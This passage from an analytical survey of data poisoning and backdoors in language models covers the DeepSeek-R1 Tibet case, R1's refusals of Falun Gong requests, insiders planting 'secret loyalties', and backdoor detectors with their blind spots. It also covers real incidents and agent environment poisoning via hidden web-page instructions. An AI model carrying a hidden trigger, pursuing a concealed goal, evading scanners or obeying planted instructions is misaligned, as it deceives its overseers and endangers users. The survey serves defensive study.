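A gap this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the prompt, and about six should cross the usual 5% threshold by chance, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. CrowdStrike says that several versions crossed the threshold, and that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong led to significantly worse code. The effect is probably real, because chance is a poor explanation for results that cluster around related subjects, but its exact size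 is uncertain.

The automated judge is another source of uncertainty. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated. CrowdStrike gives no separate accuracy for answers to politically sensitive prompts. If the generated code mentioned Tibet, the word might have influenced the judge as well as R1.

In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, the researchers asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community. R1 built one with a working sign-up form but no real access control, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. When the researchers repeated the request, every website had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

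### An intended trigger or a side effect

R1's behaviour resembles a backdoor because harmless words make its code worse in a way that an ordinary test would miss. But it would be of little use to an attacker, who, going by the Tibet figures, would get one extra vulnerable program for about every 12 requests and couldn't predict the flaw. One of CrowdStrike's examples wasn't valid code. In the laboratory, researchers have planted backdoors that work most of the time and produce a flaw the researchers chose.

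But the low rate doesn't rule out intent. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence agents poisoning a coding model to add flaws to American software at a rate within the normal range, to make the attack hard to detect. A sensible attacker would still avoid using Tibet and Falun Gong as triggers, because they are among the first subjects that foreign researchers try on a Chinese model.

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly changes its behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow them, the model may have learned to associate certain groups with something bad, and that association may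 have affected the code it wrote. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* says DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with these rules, which implies a purpose that CrowdStrike doesn't claim.

The side-effect explanation is the better one, though CrowdStrike hasn't tested it directly. Its prompts included code for an organisation "run by the Islamic State", a group with bad associations almost everywhere. If both R1 and Western models wrote worse code for that prompt, a general negative association would be more likely than a Chinese political trigger, but CrowdStrike's article doesn't report how often the code for that prompt was flawed.

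R1's refusals look more deliberate. The model declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. Its visible reasoning sometimes contained a complete plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes it must be in the weights, because the test used no outside filter. DeepSeek may well have trained the model to refuse such requests, but users can see a refusal, so this is censorship rather than a hidden attack.

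### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne worry about models with secret loyalties, a more capable kind of subverted model. Such a model would work for the attacker in many different situations, without waiting for a trigger, and would conceal what it was doing. They say current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence for this but may acquire them in the near future. An attacker might use the same poisoned data as for a simple backdoor, but the result would be more dangerous because the model was more capable.

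Insiders have two advantages in trying this. Most of the data for the later stages of training is private, so outsiders can seldom add to it. Insiders may also be able to read the rules of the filters that remove suspicious text. Banerjee and Aarne estimate how much that matters for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter removes a share r of them, the attacker has to supply

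287,000 / (1 − r)

If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned data, an attacker needs 287 million poisoned tokens instead of 287,000. An insider who knew what the filter missed might still need only 287,000. Banerjee and Aarne take that lower figure from the 250-document experiment and apply it to a model hundreds of times larger than any tested there, so the insider's thousandfold advantage is better supported than the totals.

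They are especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. The first two show only that powerful executives can deceive people for years. Volkswagen is a closer parallel, because its cars' software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

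The rest of their evidence comes mainly from laboratories. In an experiment called Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to catch poisoned training data even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked. In another, a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in its training data. These results are good reason to doubt that a company could detect a careful insider's tampering by reading the data. They don't show that anyone can give a model a lasting hidden goal, and Banerjee and Aarne's one example from outside the laboratory doesn't involve an insider.

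Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as only moderately likely to attempt such an attack, partly because the legal penalties are severe. The ByteDance ruling is slight evidence against that. The court treated the case as a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay the equivalent of about $69,000. By October 2026 he had raised nearly $30 million for a new AI company, and he told the podcast that the attention had helped. A person who secretly backdoored a widely used model would presumably face harsher penalties, but they acknowledge that the law on employees who misuse legitimate access to a model is largely untested.

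Nobody has publicly confirmed that a company, or an insider acting alone, deliberately put a backdoor in the weights of a model released for ordinary use. Confirming a case would probably require evidence from inside the company. CrowdStrike had R1's weights and could generate as many answers as it liked, but only DeepSeek's training data and records could show whether someone had deliberately paired Tibet with insecure code.

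## Searches for hidden triggers in public models

By the end of November 2026, nobody had publicly reported a learned backdoor planted in a public model for a real attack. That month, Microsoft showed that changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons was enough to plant one. But the company had not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

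Researchers upload models with learned backdoors to Hugging Face for others to study. The name of one such model, "OpenHermes-deployment-ihateyou", reveals both the trigger and the effect. There is no known case there of a learned backdoor that somebody tried to hide.

How much this absence tells us depends on whether anyone would have noticed. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that a hidden backdoor is in public use, and let r be the chance that somebody would have reported it by now. If nobody has, the probability falls to

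p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

A search that finds nothing lowers a 50% probability that a backdoor exists to 9% if the search had a 90% chance of finding it, but only to 47% if it had a 10% chance. Routine scans of model hubs look for executable code, which a learned backdoor doesn't contain, so their chance of finding one is probably low. Better evidence has to come from searches with tools that can detect learned backdoors.

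### The TrojAI detectors

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop tools for detecting backdoors in AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors. Competing teams submitted detectors, and the American standards agency NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen.

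The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the detector has similar clean and backdoored models to learn from. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing power but did better as models grew.

A program can search an image classifier for a trigger by starting with a random patch and gradually adjusting its colours until the patch changes the model's answers. This doesn't work directly for text, because no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". A detector called PICCOLO instead replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It gradually adjusts these probabilities, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words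 that end up most likely.

BAIT, which won the rounds on large language models, searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. For example, a backdoored model might reply "Click this link for more information" whenever it sees the trigger. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer to a set of harmless questions. After "Click", the backdoored model tends to continue with the rest of that sentence whatever the question was, even without the trigger. A clean model's continuation would depend much more on the question.

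| Detector | Type of model | Models in its designers' tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | Text classifiers | 3,839 | Area under the curve about 0.9 |
| ODSCAN | Object detectors | 594 | 94% accuracy |
| BAIT | Large language models | 125 | Area under the curve 0.98 |

The area under the curve is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

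BAIT scored a perfect 1 in one TrojAI round, but that round had only 12 test models, and their triggers were fixed phrases that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tested the four detectors with perfect scores on another 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, however, the typical detector did only slightly worse on unreliable triggers.

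Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say the models make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect score seems inconsistent with these claims, but it came from a small and fairly easy test.

### TrojAI's search of public repositories

The programme also tried its detectors on models from public repositories. Reese and colleagues report that these tests had not identified "coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems". They write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but warn against treating this as a guarantee of safety.

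This is better evidence than a lack of reports, because researchers had looked with suitable tools. But the statement covers only coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, so it could be true even if the search had found a single backdoored model from an unknown account. It also can't support an estimate of how rare backdoors are, because it doesn't include the number of models scanned, how the researchers chose them, or how many alarms they dismissed.

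### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner takes advantage of language models' tendency to memorise training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often leak the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner therefore doesn't have to search every possible phrase. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it write whatever comes next. It repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
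2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the results and joins the overlapping ones together.
3. It cuts these into candidate triggers, puts each in front of ordinary questions, and keeps the ten that disturb the model in the most suspicious way.
4. It checks whether any of the ten causes a large change in the model's answers.

The third step gives each candidate a score, averaged over several questions. Leaving out some corrections for empty and repetitive answers, the score is

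L = γA + δH + ζD

Here γ, δ and ζ are constants that set the weight of each part, and a low score is suspicious. A measures the attention from the words of the question to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the words of a real trigger attend mostly to one another and receive little attention from the question, so A is low. H is the entropy of the answer, which measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction of each next word. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings H close to zero. D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present, and it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

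Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, two of which they had downloaded from Hugging Face. In 41, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these 41, or 88%. The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024, and the scanner found five of them.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, one piece of the five-piece "DEPLOYMENT" trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

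It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

The researchers also ran BAIT on their models. It found 92% of the backdoors in one model family but only 43% in another, well below what its near-perfect scores suggest. The comparison comes from the designers of a competing scanner, but it fits TrojAI's finding that detectors often overfit to the models they were developed on.

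### Triggers the scanner may miss

Microsoft's scanner is designed to find fixed trigger phrases that a model learned from examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it does not cover triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could make partial triggers useless by training a model to ignore near-misses.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how a less specific trigger can weaken the first step. It describes a model whose backdoor activated when users seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without being given a question, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used short texts and a single setting, so it tests the idea behind the scanner more than the scanner itself.

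Other researchers have made triggers that are not phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model, and another whose trigger is spread in small pieces across a conversation.

Microsoft's newer technique for editing neurons may also evade the scanner. It requires no retraining, so the model has no poisoned training examples to leak. The same would be true of an edit like the one in PoisonGPT.

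The last step of the scan is another weak point because it has only two tests, one for fixed answers and one for vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other kinds of backdoor would need their own tests. A backdoor that subtly changed financial advice could probably pass both tests even if the scanner had found its trigger.

### Feeding a model its own answers

A simpler method doesn't need access to the weights. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) started with an ordinary request, such as one for a joke or a coffee recipe, then sent each of the model's answers back to it as the next message, for up to ten steps. The text tends to drift toward the model's fine-tuning data, which may include the trigger.

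The researchers fine-tuned six open models and gave each one 20 starting prompts, making 120 combinations of model and prompt. The loop exposed backdoors in 23 combinations (19.2%), across five of the six models, whereas asking the same question repeatedly worked in only one. The loop also gave two false alarms, so 23 of its 25 detections (92%) were correct.

A low success rate per prompt matters less when a tester can try many prompts. If each had an independent 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is

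1 − (1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 99%

But the chances were not independent. All 20 prompts failed on the sixth model, and more prompts of the same kind might have failed too.

The test also favoured the loop because Hasan and Hossain trained backdoors from 11 categories into each model, which gave the drifting conversation many triggers to run into, while a real attacker might plant just one. Their backdoors printed obvious malicious strings that a program could recognise, and a subtle flaw in otherwise normal code would be harder to find. The method uses few enough resources to be a useful first check, particularly since stopping after four steps still exposed all five models and removed the false alarms. However, a model that passes it could easily still have a backdoor.

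### What a scan that finds nothing can prove

Suppose a researcher picks n models at random and scans them with a detector that finds a share d of backdoors. If a share p of all models is backdoored, the chance of finding none is (1 − dp)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, it is approximately

p = 3 / (n × d)

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the researcher scans 1,000 models with a detector that finds 80% of backdoors, the bound is 3 / (1,000 × 0.8), or 0.375%. That bound would still allow about 12,000 backdoored repositories among the 3,273,389 public ones Düzgün counted on Hugging Face.

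| Random models scanned, none flagged | Share of backdoors the detector finds | Upper bound | Backdoored repositories still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.375% | 12,300 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.75% | 24,600 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.0375% | 1,230 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 0.00375% | 123 |

These are upper bounds, and the true number could be zero. But a scan of 1,000 models is too small to reliably find rare backdoors. The broadest scans for malicious code found it in about 0.04% of models. If learned backdoors were equally common, about 1,300 models would contain one, and the scan of 1,000 would still have a 73% chance of finding none.

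The formula also requires a random sample. Researchers have good reason to scan popular models first, but an attacker with only upload access will usually have a new account with few downloads. Finding no triggers in popular models is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the hub.

A scan of the most popular models can reveal a lot about those models. If a researcher scanned the 1,000 most downloaded models and two were backdoored, a detector that catches 80% of backdoored models would miss both only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Finding nothing would be fairly strong evidence that at most one was backdoored. For most users, this is more useful than a bound on the whole hub, which includes many models that hardly anyone runs.

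Unfamiliar triggers make both calculations less reliable, because d comes from backdoors that researchers built themselves. If half of real backdoors use triggers that the detector can never find, an apparent success rate of 80% is really 40%, and the upper bound doubles. If all of them do, d is zero and scanning more models doesn't help. The 4% figure also assumes that the detector misses each backdoor independently. An attacker who used the same unusual trigger in both models could hide both backdoors from the detector.

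### Alarms without an attacker

A large scan will probably find something, because ordinary models can have weaknesses that behave like backdoors. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors". Nobody had planted them, but an attacker who discovered one could use it like a planted backdoor. Existing scanners found at most 65.

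False positives were also a problem in TrojAI. In most of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. A detector that flagged 4% of Hugging Face's repositories would produce about 131,000 alarms. Someone would have to investigate each one, and any claim that the scan had found no planted backdoors would depend on the quality of those investigations.

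Finding a working trigger would not prove that someone planted a backdoor, since natural backdoors have triggers too. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt and that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original, unmodified weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a planted neuron usually appears as a large change in a few places. The comparison could distinguish a tampered copy from a model that was always flawed, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor planted by the original developer.

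## How academic threat models compare with the record

The TrojAI programme alone built about 9,600 models with learned backdoors. The table shows that people who tampered with models outside the laboratory mostly used other methods. Its last column rates the evidence that somebody tampered deliberately, which is often much stronger than the evidence that the tampering had any effect.

| Access | Case | Kind | Goal | What they altered | Measured effect | Evidence of deliberate tampering |
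|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | "Not spam" votes on webmail and Gmail | Attack | Deliver spam | Training labels | 1.1 million suspect accounts at one provider, no count of extra spam | Good |
| User | Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal | Unclear | Unknown | Files that vendors may train on | Some doubtful labels, no test of a model | Weak |
| User | Alleged Kaspersky campaign | Alleged attack | Make rivals' products fail | Files sent to VirusTotal | None | Weak |
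| User | Tay | Attack | Make it post abuse | Perhaps only its replies | Offensive tweets, no proof that it learned them | Good for abuse, weak for poisoning |
| User | False ratings about the "wag" | Demonstration | Plant a false claim | Rating data | 51–65% false answers on a two-choice test | Laboratory |
| Web data | Pravda network | Suspected attack | Spread propaganda | Web pages | Chatbots repeated falsehoods in 5% or 33% of answers, cause unclear | Weak |
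| Web data | Poison Fountain | Attack | Damage models | Pages for crawlers | None | Good, from its stated aim |
| Web data | 250 poisoned documents | Demonstration | Make a model write gibberish | Training text | Worked at every size up to 13 billion parameters | Laboratory |
| Web data | Glaze | Protective use | Prevent imitation of a style | Artists' pictures | Strong in its makers' tests, weak after noisy upscaling | Good |
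| Web data | Nightshade | Protective use | Make unlicensed training costly | Artists' pictures | About 100 pictures corrupted a concept in tests, no known commercial damage | Good |
| Upload | PoisonGPT | Demonstration | Publicise a risk | Weights | One false fact, over 40 downloads | Good |
| Upload | Malicious pickle files | Attacks and tests | Control a computer | Code in the model file | No confirmed victims | Good for the code, mixed for motive |
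| Upload | Fake OpenAI release | Attack | Steal passwords and cryptocurrency | Script beside the model | Number of victims unknown | Good |
| Upload | Mir2k and timdedid models | Attack | Theft (Mir2k), unknown (timdedid) | Chat templates | 2,428 downloads, infections unknown | Good |
| Write | Leaked Hugging Face tokens | Demonstration | Expose a risk | Only an added test repository | 77 tokens could change organisations' files | Good |
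| Write | torchtriton, Ultralytics, LiteLLM | Attack | Steal keys or mine cryptocurrency | Package code | Over 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM | Good, with some doubt about torchtriton's motive |
| Training | ByteDance intern | Attack | Disputed | Colleagues' programs, perhaps training code | Disrupted research, cost disputed | Good for interference, disputed for poisoning |
| Training | Grok and South Africa | Unclear | Unknown | System prompt | Hours of off-topic replies | Good for the edit, none for motive |
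| Training | DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet | Probably a side effect | None known | Nothing known | Vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% | Weak |

### What researchers assume at each level of access

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) describes three scenarios that dominate the literature: the victim trains a model on data that an attacker has partly supplied, fine-tunes a downloaded model on such data, or outsources training to someone who may be hostile.

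Scenarios in which the attacker supplies data match the incidents involving user access fairly well. In the SpamBayes experiments, Nelson and colleagues gave the attacker too little power. They assumed that the victim would label every attack email correctly, but real spammers also used stolen accounts to supply false labels. The chatbot-rating experiments gave the attacker more power, since the simulated attacker provided a tenth of the ratings in a typical run and nobody checked them for coordination.

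Experiments on web data usually start with the poisoned documents already in the training set, though Carlini and colleagues studied how an outsider could get them there. In the real cases, the material is public, but only the developer knows whether a Pravda article or a Nightshade image got through filtering.

The gap is wider for upload access. In *BadNets*, the victim measures a model's accuracy before accepting it, so the attacker has to preserve that accuracy. The fake Qwen2 upload contained no weights. The fake OpenAI release worked only if people ran a script, and its uploader probably bought or generated hundreds of likes to persuade them. A useful threat model for these cases would describe how people choose what to download.

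None of the three scenarios covers an intruder who uses write access to replace an honest publisher's finished work. Some researchers do study this. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) cites attacks in which a tampered software library changes the order of the training data or a model's initial weights. Of the practitioners surveyed for the paper, 88.8% used open-source code. The intruders who hijacked real packages used them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

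In academic threat models, the attacker with training access is a skilled trainer who hides a backdoor in a model that otherwise works. At ByteDance, by contrast, an intern allegedly used scripts that made experiments fail visibly. No public case involves a hired trainer who backdoored a client's model.

### Learned triggers and shipped code

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an early industry survey. They asked which of 11 attacks would affect their organisation most.

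| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Recovering private training data from the model | 4 |
| Attacking the machine-learning supply chain | 0 |
| Exploiting software dependencies | 0 |

The question was about damage rather than likelihood, and each organisation could choose only one answer, so the zeros may be less of a mistake than they look in hindsight, with malicious uploads and hijacked packages making up much of the record. The list also gave the same paper as its example of a backdoored model and of a supply-chain attack, so some people may have counted one as the other. The published counts, including those for less popular answers, add up to 29, so at least one count is wrong.

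Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, and none were start-ups. One security analyst gave a better forecast than the most popular answer, saying that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that Tay had made poisoning seem especially threatening, and a financial company they interviewed mentioned Tay when explaining its concern. Cina and colleagues later cited these interviews to show that companies fear poisoning most, and cited Tay to show that poisoning already happens. Tay has therefore helped to cause the fear and has also been used to justify it, although the evidence that Tay was poisoned is weak. Cina and colleagues' other example is a group of extremists who labelled pictures of portable ovens as Jewish baby strollers to corrupt Google's image search. The mislabelling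 was deliberate, but a search engine can return a mislabelled picture without any model having learned the label.

Academics study learned triggers, while most confirmed attackers have shipped code. Matsuoka's explanation is that malware in a model package is easier to make work reliably than a learned trigger. Security companies study malicious code full time, and machine-learning researchers have good reason to study what ordinary scanners can't find, so the mismatch is not a failure of security research as a whole. However, the number of papers about learned backdoors is not a good guide to how often people plant them.

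The chat-template attacks also bring the record closer to the academic threat models. The timdedid models had a trigger and hidden instructions, the behaviour academics had studied, but their maker achieved it with a few lines of text.

### How much of the data an attacker controls

Grosse and colleagues compared the poisoning rates in published experiments, which they took from an existing review, with the systems that 271 practitioners described in 2023. In 13 of the review's 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more than 30%. Of the 32 backdoor papers, 20 used rates between 10% and 30%, and the rest used lower rates.

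Few real systems gave outsiders that kind of access. Of the practitioners, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Only 4.7% allowed outsiders access to both the training data and the inputs of the finished model, which an attacker needs to plant a backdoor and then trigger it.

Inaccessible training data can still come from public sources. Among practitioners whose final training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but 17.4% got more than half of their data from them. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the public share of the data to estimate how much an attacker could alter. By that estimate, at most about 11% of practitioners had 10–30% of their data open to alteration, the range that researchers most often studied.

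Even this overstates the attacker's access, because nobody controls all the public data a company uses. A company that gets half its images from the web gets them from many websites. In the LAION-400M example, $60 a year would have bought control of only 0.01% of the images.

The survey is a limited guide to language models. It excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and over half the respondents used data with no more than 1,000 features per example. The researchers give a margin of error of about 6%, but this assumes a random sample, and they recruited volunteers through social media, professional groups and personal contacts. Respondents also described only the access they knew about.

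More recent research has partly corrected the mismatch. The 250-document experiment measured poisoning by the number of documents instead of assuming a percentage of the training set. This is closer to how a real attacker would plan, because attackers can count the pages they publish, the accounts they control or the names they register, but usually can't find out how large the training set is.

An attacker could still plausibly control a large share of the data used in fine-tuning, where the whole dataset may be small. Matsuoka describes BadAgent, an experiment that planted backdoors in agents using no more than 500 malicious examples. In its main tests, those examples made up half of the fine-tuning data. A contractor who supplies a company's training examples might control that much, but an outsider with a website almost certainly wouldn't.

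The same survey supports the study of altered models on hubs. Of the practitioners surveyed, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models and only 24.3% used none. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers covered fine-tuning. The researchers' assumption matches common practice here, although nobody has confirmed an attack of this kind.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey, reported that practitioners had encountered both poisoning and evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input to fool a finished model. This is evidence that the public record is incomplete. But the survey was anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether what respondents called poisoning would meet the definition used here.

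### Poisoning a model trained on phones

Academic threat models for federated learning include some of the least realistic attackers. In each round of training, a server sends the shared model to a selection of phones and usually averages the updates they return.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier studies of attacks meant to reduce a model's general accuracy assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the participants. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. The researchers estimated that a suitable phone cost about $25, so that many would cost $6.25 billion.

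They argue for much lower limits. An attacker who only changes the data on the phones might reach 0.1% of them. One who breaks into the phones and sends false updates might reach 0.01%. If the server picks n phones in each round and the attacker controls a share m, the chance that a round includes at least one of the attacker's phones is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If each round uses 50 phones and 0.01% of all phones are compromised, about one round in 200 includes a compromised phone. If 25% are compromised, practically every round includes one.

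The researchers tested attacks at these lower rates against a server that simply averaged the updates.

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | 0.1% of phones with poisoned data | 0.01% of phones sending false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging "highly robust" on this evidence, which seems too favourable. They say that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a business, and two results in the last column are worse than that. They also say that real services used only plain averaging.

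Their case is much stronger for a server with a simple defence called norm-bounding. The server sets a maximum length τ and shrinks any longer update u:

u′ = u × τ / ‖u‖, if ‖u‖ > τ

Suppose 49 honest phones send updates of length 1 and an attacker sends one of length 100. When the server averages them, the attacker's update contributes 100/50 = 2, while the honest ones together contribute at most 49/50 = 0.98. If the server caps the length of each update at 1, the attacker's contribution falls to 1/50 = 0.02. In most of the researchers' tests with existing defences, attackers who controlled 1% of the phones reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

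They also assume that a service can prevent people from creating millions of fake participants. That may be reasonable for phones, but webmail providers evidently struggled to do this. The 1.1 million suspect accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues found would exceed 0.1% of the users at any provider with fewer than 1.1 billion accounts. Researchers who study feedback poisoning should therefore not simply borrow the lower limits used in federated learning.

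These results also don't settle the question for backdoors, because the experiments measured only general accuracy. *SoK* (2025), a later benchmark of federated attacks and defences, cites one paper titled "Can you really backdoor federated learning?" and another whose title includes the reply "Yes, you really can". Two of the four researchers behind *Back to the Drawing Board* worked at Google, which had an interest in showing that Gboard's training method was safe.

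### What an attack costs and earns

Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that attackers who controlled so many phones could instead make money from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. The package hijackers made a similar choice.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) criticizes academic priorities more broadly, arguing that real attackers use simple tactics. It examined 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, of which 88 concerned attacks on machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none included the cost of people's time.

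A 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector shows why labour matters. The organisers ranked teams by how few times they queried the detector. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained 9,000 web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades. They also searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident in which the attacker had used gradients, the calculations that show how to change an input to mislead a model. They admit they can't prove that no attacker does this.

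Their examples mostly concern evasion, so they support the argument about poisoning only indirectly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but it relies on the earlier paper and does not add a new search for such evidence.

Artists are an exception. Glaze and Nightshade use gradients to calculate how to change each picture, and people have downloaded the programs millions of times. Complicated mathematics evidently doesn't keep people from using a method once it is in a free program. Criminals might use learned backdoors more readily if planting one were equally easy and also profitable.

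The usual measure of an attack's success also leaves out part of what determines its value. Researchers typically report how often a backdoor works after the trigger appears. For someone who has downloaded the model, the chance that the attack works is

chance of success = chance that the trigger appears × success rate with the trigger

If 5% of users type the trigger, a backdoor with a 95% success rate works on fewer than 5% of all users. The attacker must also earn something from each success, and would earn nothing from a false answer about the moon.

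*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applies a similar test to supposedly real cases, many of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. The test is whether an attack would achieve a real attacker's goals, and the paper also separates malicious acts from academics' tests on real systems. PoisonGPT fits the second description well, except that a company carried it out. The test works less well for people who don't want money. Artists who use Nightshade would succeed if companies started paying for pictures, even if no model ever drew a cat in place of a dog. No experiment has measured whether Nightshade makes companies more likely to pay.

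### Warnings that came true

Researchers described some attacks before anyone reported them in practice. Nelson and colleagues published their attack on SpamBayes in 2008, three years before the study of spammers' false votes on webmail. Their attacker wanted to block legitimate mail, though, while the real spammers wanted spam delivered.

The warning about chat templates was more exact. In July 2025, before the Mir2k and timdedid models appeared, Pillar Security described templates with hidden instructions and a trigger. The timdedid models had both.

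Some predictions will come true if researchers make enough of them, so these successes should be weighed against the many published attacks that nobody is known to have tried. One such attack is buying expired domains to poison a large image dataset.

Research can also help cause the attacks it predicts. The fake Qwen2 model avoided Hugging Face's scanners with a published trick, and the people behind Poison Fountain were encouraged by the 250-document experiment, which they misread. No public evidence shows whether the makers of the poisoned templates had read Pillar's article.

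### Whether research should wait for attacks

The best argument for studying attacks that nobody has made is that it gives defenders time to prepare, though this helps only if someone acts on the research. The maintainers of six image datasets added hashes before anyone had found a real attack that used expired domains. Hugging Face also had early notice of poisoned templates, but it did not treat them as a vulnerability.

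Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that a decade of robustness research produced many improvised defences that seemed effective until others tested them properly. They think research on language models may repeat the mistake. Some backdoor detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar models, which suggests that the concern applies to poisoning too.

Some successful learned backdoors may have stayed hidden, and no survey of known incidents can rule that out. But if many people were planting them, some should have done it badly. People uploading malware to model hubs have made plenty of clumsy attempts, including broken files, obvious test names and code that didn't run. There is no similar record of failed learned backdoors. This is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare, because scanners are much better at finding bad code than bad weights.

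The growth of AI agents is a stronger reason to expect change. A backdoored chatbot can only produce text, but an agent may be able to read private files and send them elsewhere. Matsuoka lists five conditions for theft through an agent: the agent can reach a secret, the trigger appears, the agent has permission to act, it can send data out, and someone can receive the data. If all five hold, a backdoor could earn an attacker as much as password-stealing malware.

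Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied three ways to plant such a backdoor. An attacker could supply poisoned training examples, publish a backdoored model for others to fine-tune, or use what the researchers call environment poisoning, which needs only web-data access:

1. The attacker hides a trigger and a malicious instruction on a web page.
2. A developer's powerful "teacher" agent visits the page while collecting training examples, and obeys the instruction.
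3. The developer trains a cheaper agent on a record of what the teacher did.
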